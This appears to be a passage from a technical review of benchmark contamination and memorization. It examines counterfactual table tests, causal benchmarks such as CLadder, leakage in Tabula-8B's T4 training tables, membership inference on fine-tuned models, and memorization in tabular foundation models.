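Even with perfect grading, a counterfactual gap has two possible sources. On the original database, a model can answer from memory when it fails to follow the tables, which raises its score. On the false database, memory can intrude on an answer that the model would otherwise have read correctly, which lowers its score. Suppose one knew the model's accuracy on an equally difficult database about which it remembers nothing. Then

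gap = (original − unknown) + (unknown − counterfactual)

The first term is the help from recall, and the second is the interference.

At Level 3, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 77% on the original tables and 58% on tables that contradict known facts. If it would score 58% on unfamiliar data, the 19-point gap comes entirely from recall raising its original score. If it would score 77%, the gap comes entirely from recalled facts interfering with its reading of the altered tables. A company that asks the model about its own customers should expect 58% in the first case and 77% in the second, because the model has no memorized facts about them to help or mislead it.

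Studies of text suggest that a model's prior knowledge can interfere with its use of contradictory information. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when the required answer contradicted what it had learned, except on tasks that need no knowledge. Models relied on their own knowledge more often when the text was less plausible. This matters for ContraTable because its one-for-one exchanges can produce very implausible facts. A smaller change, such as moving a club to a neighboring city, might cause less interference.

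Stronger models don't necessarily adopt the answer in the text they are given. *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, from November 2026, found that current models usually adopted that answer on all but one of its datasets. GPT and Claude kept their own answer more often than the other models, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Gemini's result is consistent with its smaller gap in ContraTable, though the tasks are different. Gemini and two open models also mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a tester who sees only the final reply would miss many cases in which the model had detected the conflict.

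### A third version with invented entities

A tester could measure the two terms by adding a third database in which all the countries, clubs and players are made up. The rows, dates, links and 214 templates would stay the same.

| Version | Real Madrid's row becomes | What memory does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Real Madrid, Spain | helps |
| Counterfactual | Real Madrid, Italy | interferes |
| Invented | Sporting Valdoro, Merenia | nothing |

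The invented names should look ordinary and be about as long as the real ones, because strange spellings break into more tokens and may be harder for a model to copy. The tester should also ask the questions without any tables. If a model then does better than guessing on the invented version, it must be getting clues from the wording.

Asking about the real names without tables also shows which facts the model knows. Interference should appear only on questions about those facts, so if the gap is just as large for obscure players whose details the model can't supply, something else is causing it. Wang and Liu plan to add this test and to check whether wrong answers match the original database, as "Madrid" does in the example above. They also mention testing values absent from a model's training data, which would come close to the third version.

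Other tests could adopt the same design. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026), for example, links false tables to false text passages and networks of facts, so the reasoning needed to answer a question may start in a table and end in another source.

### Recalling causes and effects

Recall is also a problem in research on causal questions. A standard benchmark, the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, contains 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. The task is to decide which variable influences the other. The benchmark was designed for algorithms that work from the measurements, but language models can often answer from the variable names alone.

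In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether models had memorized this benchmark by having them complete parts of it. GPT-4 recalled 61% of the cells and 25% of the rows, and GPT-3.5 recalled 59% and 20%. The row figures are better evidence of memorization, since a model might guess some cells from the rest of the row. GPT-4 had therefore very likely seen the file, but this doesn't show that it needed the file to answer, since it could have learned from any geography textbook that temperature falls with altitude.

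*Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show causal inference, especially when the model isn't given the measurements. It also quotes a warning from the benchmark's creators that some of the listed answers may be wrong. Any such mistakes could be used to test for recall, because a model that gives a listed answer that contradicts general knowledge is probably recalling the file.

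*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal statements that occur in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Memorization usually takes many repetitions, however, and the study didn't establish that the models had memorized those statements.

### CLadder's three versions

CLadder, a causal benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, already has versions much like the three proposed for ContraTable. Each question describes in words which variables influence which, usually gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes or no answer. A program computed the correct answers. About a third of the questions are counterfactual in the causal sense.

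*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) describes three versions of the questions. The commonsense version uses realistic relationships. The anti-commonsense version replaces one of the variables with an unrelated concept, giving statements such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". The nonsense version uses made-up words, as in "zory affects gwet".

The table shows accuracy in percent. Vamosi and Forkert give the figures for the first three models. The GPT-5.5 figures come from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), which used newly generated questions instead of the commonsense version.

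| Model | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, guided through the steps | 69.3 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 77.6 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.1 |

By this measure, realistic variables helped the models by at most about two points, and strange ones hurt them by at most about 1.5 points through interference. These results are very different from ContraTable's. One reason may be that the models could reason at length. Vamosi and Forkert also told the two open models that answers might go against common sense, which would reduce interference. A CLadder question states the relevant facts in a few sentences, so there is less to search through.

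Equal scores on the three versions show that the models weren't relying much on facts about the world, but the models still may not have reasoned about causes. All three versions come from the same question generator, so they share patterns that don't depend on the words used. Clarke and colleagues found, for example, that one can answer many of the questions about treatment effects by checking which of the first two probabilities is larger. A random forest that saw only simple features, such as those probabilities and certain phrases, reached 87% on new questions. Four open models started between 52% and 64%, and all passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

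Clarke and colleagues think the most likely reason strong models score well is that they saw CLadder questions in training and learned such patterns. Their own results on one type of question are evidence against this. In an example of this type, talent and effort both help students get into an elite college. The two are negatively correlated among those admitted, because a student with less talent must have worked harder to get in. When the question is whether talent affects effort, CLadder's answer is always "no", or "yes" if the question contains "not", which is a very easy pattern to learn.

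| Method | All questions | Talent-and-effort type |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 |

GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than chance on these questions, which a model that had learned the generator's patterns should answer easily. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy by 13 points, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was calculating something.

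The strongest evidence for shortcuts is that the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when Clarke and colleagues deleted probabilities needed for the calculation. But these questions had meaningful variables, so the models may have guessed some answers from world knowledge, such as that smoking harms the lungs. Repeating the deletion on the nonsense version would rule that out. If accuracy stayed well above 50% there, the models would have to be using patterns in the questions.

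Clarke and colleagues also tried a similar benchmark, CounterBench, on which every GPT model scored between 49% and 52%. They conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalize. The result is hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did equally badly, while the random forest scored 79%. The models may all have failed because the prompt asked for one-word answers, or because they interpreted the questions differently from the benchmark's creators. Reading a sample of the models' full solutions would help to tell which.

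## Models whose training tables can be searched or chosen

Testers of GPT-4, Claude or Gemini have to infer from the model's answers whether its training data included a benchmark table, because the developers don't publish that data. A few research models come with their training tables, which testers can search for benchmark data. Testers can also choose which tables a model trains on. They can then find out directly whether a row was available to the model, although they still have to work out how much it helped.

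### Tabula-8B and its training tables

The best-studied case is Tabula-8B, a language model further trained on many tables written as text. Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt made it from Meta's open model Llama 3 8B (*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, 2024). They filtered its training collection, T4, from TabLib, a set of 627 million tables from GitHub and the web archive Common Crawl. T4 contains about four million tables with 2.1 billion rows in total. They released the model, the training tables and the test data.

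For each table, a program picked one suitable column at random as the target. It then wrote each row as text ("The date is 2015-03-22. The precipitation is 1.0."), followed by a question and the possible answers. The model was trained only to predict the answer, and it could see earlier rows from the same table, which trained it to learn from labeled examples. In a smaller training run where the model couldn't see earlier rows, adding examples to the prompt didn't help and eventually made its predictions worse.

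Gardner and colleagues tested Tabula-8B on 329 public datasets. With no labeled examples, it was 17 percentage points more accurate than random guessing. When all three models had the same 1 to 32 examples, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 points more accurate than TabPFN and XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program.

### A search by column names

Many people upload benchmark datasets to GitHub, so Gardner and colleagues checked whether T4 contained their test data. They flagged a dataset if some table in T4 had all of its column names, but did not compare rows. This flagged 102 of the 329 datasets, or 62 if the number of columns also had to match.

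Tabula-8B did better on the datasets that were not flagged, and its lead over XGBoost was larger there. Its accuracy was also not clearly related to the number of matching tables. Gardner and colleagues found no clear evidence that overlap affected the results. They add that the model was trained on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, with no table repeated.

The comparison is reassuring about the overall ranking, but it can't measure the effect of overlap because the two groups of datasets differ in other ways. The flagged datasets tend to have generic column names such as "v1", which give a language model less information. XGBoost, which ignores column names, also did worse on the flagged datasets, so they are probably harder too. These disadvantages could hide some benefit from recall.

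Matching column names also sorts some datasets into the wrong group. An unrelated table can share a dataset's generic column names, and a real copy can have different ones. For example, a table about women's employment in the United States has a column named "kids618", which is named "k618" in a copy in T4. Gardner and colleagues give stock tables, with columns such as "Open" and "Close", as an example of likely false matches, but a later search found rows from several of them in T4.

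### Lift by type of task

Gorla and Puduppully (2026) ran that search as part of a reanalysis, *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*. They used 165 of the datasets, all from a collection of Kaggle tables called UniPredict, and put four labeled examples in each prompt.

They first replaced random guessing with the majority-class baseline. On a table about strokes, Tabula-8B was right 94.9% of the time, 45 points better than random guessing between two labels. But 94.9% of the people in the table had the same label, so the model's lift over the majority-class baseline was zero.

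| Type of task | Datasets | Median lift, in points | Datasets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Several categories | 55 | -0.3 | 30 |
| Quartiles of a number | 46 | 32.6 | 5 |

In a quartile task, the tester divides a numeric column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the values, and asks the model which range contains a hidden value. Quartile tasks account for most of Tabula-8B's average lift of 14.6 points. On ordinary classification, Tabula-8B typically did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer.

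Lift makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. The baseline for a quartile task is about 25%, so a model can gain up to 75 points, whereas on the stroke table it could gain only five. A model with no lift may also have found some signal. To check for this, Gorla and Puduppully calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the accuracy expected if the model's answers were shuffled at random among the rows. On a table of Uber trips, Tabula-8B's accuracy was 84.5%, well below the constant-answer baseline of 93.2%, but its kappa was 0.17, so it had learned something about the rarer labels. Kappa was negative for only 12 of the 165 datasets, while lift was zero or negative for 65.

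The benchmark also counts some tables repeatedly. Ten of the 64 two-label datasets appear to be copies of Pima Diabetes, judging by their names and their identical baseline of 65.1%. Tabula-8B's lift on them ranged from 2.6 to 6.3 points, so this one table noticeably influences the median.

### Three kinds of leakage

Gorla and Puduppully then searched T4 for test data from the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B was most accurate. They report three forms of leakage across eight of the datasets.

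T4 contained a complete copy of the women's employment table, including the labels for all 753 rows. The labels record whether each woman was in the labor force. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on this dataset.

Test records of daily stock and Bitcoin prices appeared in several tables. The Bitcoin record for May 27, 2019 was in three parts of T4, and the one for April 20, 2021 was in four. Each copy included the closing price, which the model had to place in a quartile. Gorla and Puduppully found similar matches for Netflix, Yahoo and Tesla.

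In the third form, training tables unrelated to the test data contain the answer. For example, one task is to predict the weekday of a Peloton workout from information that includes its date. T4 contained none of the workouts, but 844 records in unrelated tables paired November 30, 2021 with "Tuesday". Most of these records came from power grid logs. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage, because the model could recall the weekday instead of calculating it.

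Such a fact is world knowledge rather than contamination, since it would help with any table containing that date. They are still right that a high score on this task is weak evidence of skill with tables. Testing the model on dates decades in the future, which rarely occur in logs, would help show whether it can calculate weekdays.

Finding a row in T4 doesn't prove that Tabula-8B trained on it, although Gorla and Puduppully write as if it did. Suppose that the training run used a random 8% of the tables. A table with one copy in T4 would then have an 8% chance of inclusion, and a record with copies in four tables would have a chance of

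1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28%

Even then, the model would have been trained to predict the label only if the program had picked that column as the target. But the search may have missed other copies, and Llama 3's original training data may have included the same data before Gardner and colleagues trained it further.

### Answers that are visible in the question

High scores on these datasets don't require recall, because the other columns often give the answer away. Here is the Bitcoin question for May 27, 2019, with the wording simplified and the numbers rounded:

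```
Predict the value of Close. The possible answers are:
less than 764.11
between 764.11 and 7697.92
between 7697.92 and 20297.03
greater than 20297.03

The Date is 2019-05-27. The Open is 8674.07. The High is 8907.17.
The Low is 8668.71. The Adj Close is 8805.78.
```

A closing price must lie between the day's low and high, and here both fall in the third range. The adjusted close is usually the same as the close, so a model can answer the question without forecasting or remembering Bitcoin prices.

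XGBoost's scores confirm that these questions are easy. XGBoost is not pretrained on any table, yet in Gardner and colleagues' results it reached about 90% on the five price series in the top ten after training on 32 labeled rows. It reached 98.6% on the women's employment table. That table lists the hours each woman worked, and a woman who worked for pay was in the labor force.

Tabula-8B scored 89% on the employment table with no examples and 99% with four. If it had been reciting labels, it might have done well from the start, but the examples could also have helped by showing that the labels were 0 and 1 rather than the "no" and "yes" in T4's copy. The training collection certainly contains this table, but there is little evidence that this raised the score.

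Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge that the price columns offer a shortcut, and they attribute the scores to some combination of the shortcut and memorization. Testing the model on prices recorded after the T4 tables were collected could separate the two. If its accuracy stayed at 99%, it would not need the memorized records.

### Training a second model without T4

To find out what training on T4 contributed, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned another copy of Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, a dataset with no tables. It consists of 50,000 general instructions with answers, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The resulting model is also called Alpaca. The results below are averages over the 119 datasets with ordinary labels.

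| Model | Accuracy | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | -9.4 |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 |

Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, and its improvement over the original Llama was about 69% as large as Tabula-8B's. Gorla and Puduppully conclude that most of Tabula-8B's performance comes from a general ability to follow instructions.

The 92.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common label would be right about 57% of the time, which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Alpaca achieved only a quarter of Tabula-8B's lift, the measure Gorla and Puduppully prefer. The original Llama is also a very low starting point. It scored 0% on one table of Netflix prices with four possible answers, so it evidently failed to answer in the required form.

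The known leakage also does not explain most of Tabula-8B's lead over Alpaca. When Gorla and Puduppully removed five datasets they considered contaminated, the lead shrank only from 4.9 to 4.1 points. Training on T4 therefore seems to have helped Tabula-8B slightly on other tables too.

### Stock prices and everything else

Alpaca did poorly on quartile tasks, with an average lift of 5.6 points compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully suspected that the model was unfamiliar with answers such as "between 764.11 and 7697.92". They trained another version, Alpaca+Q, on an additional 10,000 quartile questions from 20 of the datasets, and compared the models on the remaining 26.

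| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca+Q's lift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and financial | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 | 17.9 |
| Other | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 | -0.1 |

Alpaca+Q closed 71% of the gap. Tabula-8B's remaining advantage was entirely on the stock and financial data, where the search had found leakage. Gorla and Puduppully attribute this advantage to contamination.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The 10,000 extra questions contained real table rows with their answers, so they provided more than practice with the format. Two of the 20 datasets were a gold price series and the share price of the game company Roblox, so Alpaca+Q had been trained on a task very similar to the Bitcoin question. It then scored between 62% and 88% on the ten stock and Bitcoin series in the test. Like XGBoost's results, these scores suggest that the input columns reveal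 much of the answer. Tabula-8B may have led because it had memorized the prices, or because it had far more training in comparing numbers.

The claim that Tabula-8B had no advantage elsewhere is based on 14 datasets on which it did poorly. The test had to exclude the 20 datasets used to train Alpaca+Q, 18 of which were not price series. According to the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix, Tabula-8B's average lift on those 18 was about 35 points, compared with 8 for the original Alpaca. A different split might have produced quite different results in the "other" row.

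The control, Alpaca+Q, may also be contaminated. Four of its training datasets concern medical insurance costs and appear to be copies of one table. The test included a fifth insurance dataset, probably from the same source. Alpaca+Q scored 83% on it, against 66% for Tabula-8B and 32% for the original Alpaca. Judging by the paper's averages, this dataset is in the financial group. On the ten price series alone, Tabula-8B's lead was about 23 points.

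### What the shared base model already knew

Tabula-8B and both versions of Alpaca started from Llama 3, whose training data Meta has not disclosed. Alpaca's fine-tuning data contained no tables, but Llama 3's original training data may have included many of the test datasets. Comparing Tabula-8B with Alpaca can show what T4 added, but not how much of Alpaca's accuracy comes from recall.

In the Pokémon task, a model predicts a Pokémon's type, such as Water or Dragon, from its name and battle statistics. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the 98 Pokémon that Alpaca got wrong and found all of them with the correct types. They suggest that memorizing these records gave Tabula-8B its advantage.

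| Model | Accuracy on Pokémon types |
|---|---|
| Always the most common type | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% |
| Alpaca | 88.2% |
| Alpaca+Q | 96.8% |
| Tabula-8B | 99.0% |

Alpaca+Q wasn't trained on T4 but was only about two points behind. Llama 3 must therefore have learned most of the types before fine-tuning, which made it better at producing them. The search also covered only the Pokémon that Alpaca missed. If T4 lists nearly every Pokémon, finding those 98 in it doesn't explain why only one model got them right.

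The whole search has the same problem, because it covered only the highest-scoring datasets, and low-scoring ones may be in T4 just as often. Copies of Pima Diabetes and Titanic are common on GitHub, so T4 probably contains both. But Tabula-8B averaged 69.1% on the ten apparent Pima copies, hardly better than Alpaca's 68.7%. On three copies of Titanic, it scored between 75% and 79%, about the accuracy of predicting that every woman lived and every man died. It should have done much better if it had recalled the fates of passengers such as Mrs. Cumings.

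Gardner and colleagues compared all the datasets but matched only column names. Gorla and Puduppully looked for actual records, but only from datasets on which Tabula-8B scored high. They say that they lacked the resources to search T4 exhaustively, and that their search can detect contamination but cannot rule it out. Searching for rows from a random sample of datasets would show whether leakage is more common where Tabula-8B does well.

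### Seven recommendations

Gorla and Puduppully also reviewed five influential papers on language models and tables, including TabLLM by Hegselmann and colleagues. None reported a majority-class baseline or searched for contamination. Their recommendations are:

1. Report the majority-class baseline, the original model's results and a measure such as kappa.
2. Report each type of task separately.
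3. Release the evaluation code and the model's predictions.
4. Look for renamed copies and scattered records as well as identical rows, and assume that stock prices and Kaggle data are contaminated unless there is evidence that they aren't.
5. Check that a task can't be solved from one obvious column or a well-known fact.
6. Compare the model with one that has learned to follow instructions but has had no training on tables.
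7. As a reviewer or user, expect these checks and be suspicious of near-perfect scores.

The first two take almost no effort and would have revealed the main weakness in Tabula-8B's results. The sixth is useful, but the comparison model needs the same contamination checks as the model under test. Running a simple method such as XGBoost on every task would also help, since it quickly reveals questions that contain their own answers.

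### Planting tables and looking for traces

Researchers who search a training collection still cannot rerun the training without the leaked rows and compare the results. They can instead fine-tune a model on a random half of some data, so that the two halves should differ only in whether the model trained on them during the experiment.

German, Antebi and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Tab-MIA* to study membership inference, or working out from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. They fine-tuned four open models with three to eight billion parameters on three collections of Wikipedia tables, and on Adult and California Housing, which they split into blocks of 20 rows.

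Their most successful method takes the probability the model assigns to each token of a table, adjusts it for the model's general uncertainty at that point, and averages the lowest 20% of the adjusted values. Text the model was trained on should contain fewer unlikely tokens and so have a higher average.

The table shows the AUC for one of the models, Mistral 7B, on tables written in CSV style. A value of 0.5 means the method distinguishes the two halves no better than chance.

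| Data | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.715 |
| California Housing | 0.578 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| WikiTableQuestions (Wikipedia tables) | 0.697 | 0.884 | 0.977 |

The method could identify most of the Wikipedia tables after three training passes, but it could barely detect Adult or California Housing after one. This gives some support to Gardner and colleagues' argument that training on a table once may not matter much, although Tabula-8B's training was far larger and its tables may have had several near-copies.

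Adult may be harder to detect because its rows are so alike. The models may also have seen both halves of this well-known dataset before the experiment began, which would make the halves more similar. A new or private table would avoid that problem.

The text format made a large difference. Mistral's AUC on California Housing was 0.926 when tables were written as pairs such as "Age: 30", but 0.506 when they were written in HTML. German and colleagues suggest that HTML's many tags distract from the values.

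Detection also worked less well when the test used a different format from training. After Gemma 3 4B had trained on tables in Markdown, a simple text layout, the AUC was 0.852 for tests in Markdown and between 0.654 and 0.706 for tests in the other five formats. A recitation test that relies on CSV could therefore miss a table that a model had learned from web pages.

In another experiment, German and colleagues looked for traces of WikiTableQuestions in the models before any fine-tuning. They lacked tables that the models had definitely not seen, so they generated some with GPT-4o mini. The AUC ranged from 0.576 to 0.720, which they interpret as a sign of memorization. But the method may only have detected differences between real and generated tables.

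None of these results shows how much a model's accuracy rises because of exposure. Testers could measure this directly with the same design, as Magar and Schwartz did with text, by asking the fine-tuned model to predict labels in both halves. The gain from having seen the rows would be the model's accuracy on the half it had trained on minus its accuracy on the other half.

### Whether early exposure fades

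In these experiments, models are tested soon after they see a table, whereas a commercial model may see one early in training and then train on trillions of other tokens. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), another study led by Bordt, examined the effect of further training by planting the answers to text benchmarks in the training data. It found that the resulting advantage on those benchmarks can disappear as training continues.

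*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions, from seven benchmarks, and got similar results. Planted answers raised accuracy more when they were repeated more often, and the effect weakened with further training. For answers planted 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after the model had trained on five times as much text as a common rule recommends for its size. It also remained significant for the least repeated answers, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect this is because the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

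Magar and Schwartz's results don't fit this pattern well, since their model made the most use of copies that came early in training. Their model was much smaller, and they fine-tuned it on the task before testing it.

Models probably forget little of the most famous tables during training. The web may well contain more than 144 copies of the Titanic file, and these would appear throughout training, not just at the beginning. A model is more likely to forget an obscure dataset that appears only once or twice. Nobody seems to have tested this with tables, whose long decimals and similar rows may be harder to retain than the answers to quiz questions.

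### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN can't reproduce a file on request, because they don't generate text and can only predict labels that appear in their input. They could still store some of their training data in their weights.

Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, developed a test for this called ICLMEM. The idea is to give the model labeled rows that contain no useful information. For Mrs. Cumings, the input could look like this:

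```
Pclass = 1, Sex = female, Age = 38, Survived = 0
Pclass = 1, Sex = female, Age = 38, Survived = 1
Pclass = 1, Sex = female, Age = 38, Survived = ?
```

The two labeled rows differ only in the outcome, so a model that relies on them has no basis for favoring either answer. If it favors 1, it may have memorized the passenger's record, or it may generally predict that women in first class survived.

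To tell these apart, Capano and Böhler fine-tuned a model called ConTextTab on some rows of a table and held back others with a similar mix of labels. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions for each row, to correct for rows that were easy from the start. They also varied the input in 48 ways, such as by reordering the rows or repeating one of the labels, and averaged the results.

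The researchers tried to make memorization as likely as possible by training the model on a single table, with the same combinations of rows, for up to 500 passes. Across 1,128 tests on ten tables, they found signs of memorization on eight tables, with an AUC of at most 0.67. When the model had to predict 50 rows in each training step, 12% of the tests gave a signal, compared with only 1.8% at 512 rows per step.

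Under more realistic conditions, with several tables and changing combinations of rows, the number of tables with a signal fell from five to one. That signal appeared only after ten passes, whereas such models normally train for two to five.

Some of the weaker signals could be due to chance, because Capano and Böhler ran many tests and counted any AUC above 0.5 as detectable. The best individual results are more convincing. On a table of beer ratings, the method identified 49% of the training rows while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. The study covers one model and doesn't measure whether the memorized labels affect predictions when the labeled rows are informative, as they are in normal use.

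A model trained only on synthetic tables can't memorize real ones during training. TabPFN's developers trained it on program-generated datasets to predict hidden labels from the labeled rows, which taught it a general method for finding patterns. Since none of those rows came from a real file, the model can't have memorized which Titanic passengers survived. When it predicts survival well, it must be learning from the passengers in its input.

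This also means the model has no world knowledge. It can't make a prediction without labeled examples. Capano and Böhler note that some recent tabular models are also trained on real tables to improve performance. For those models, testers again need to know which tables were included.
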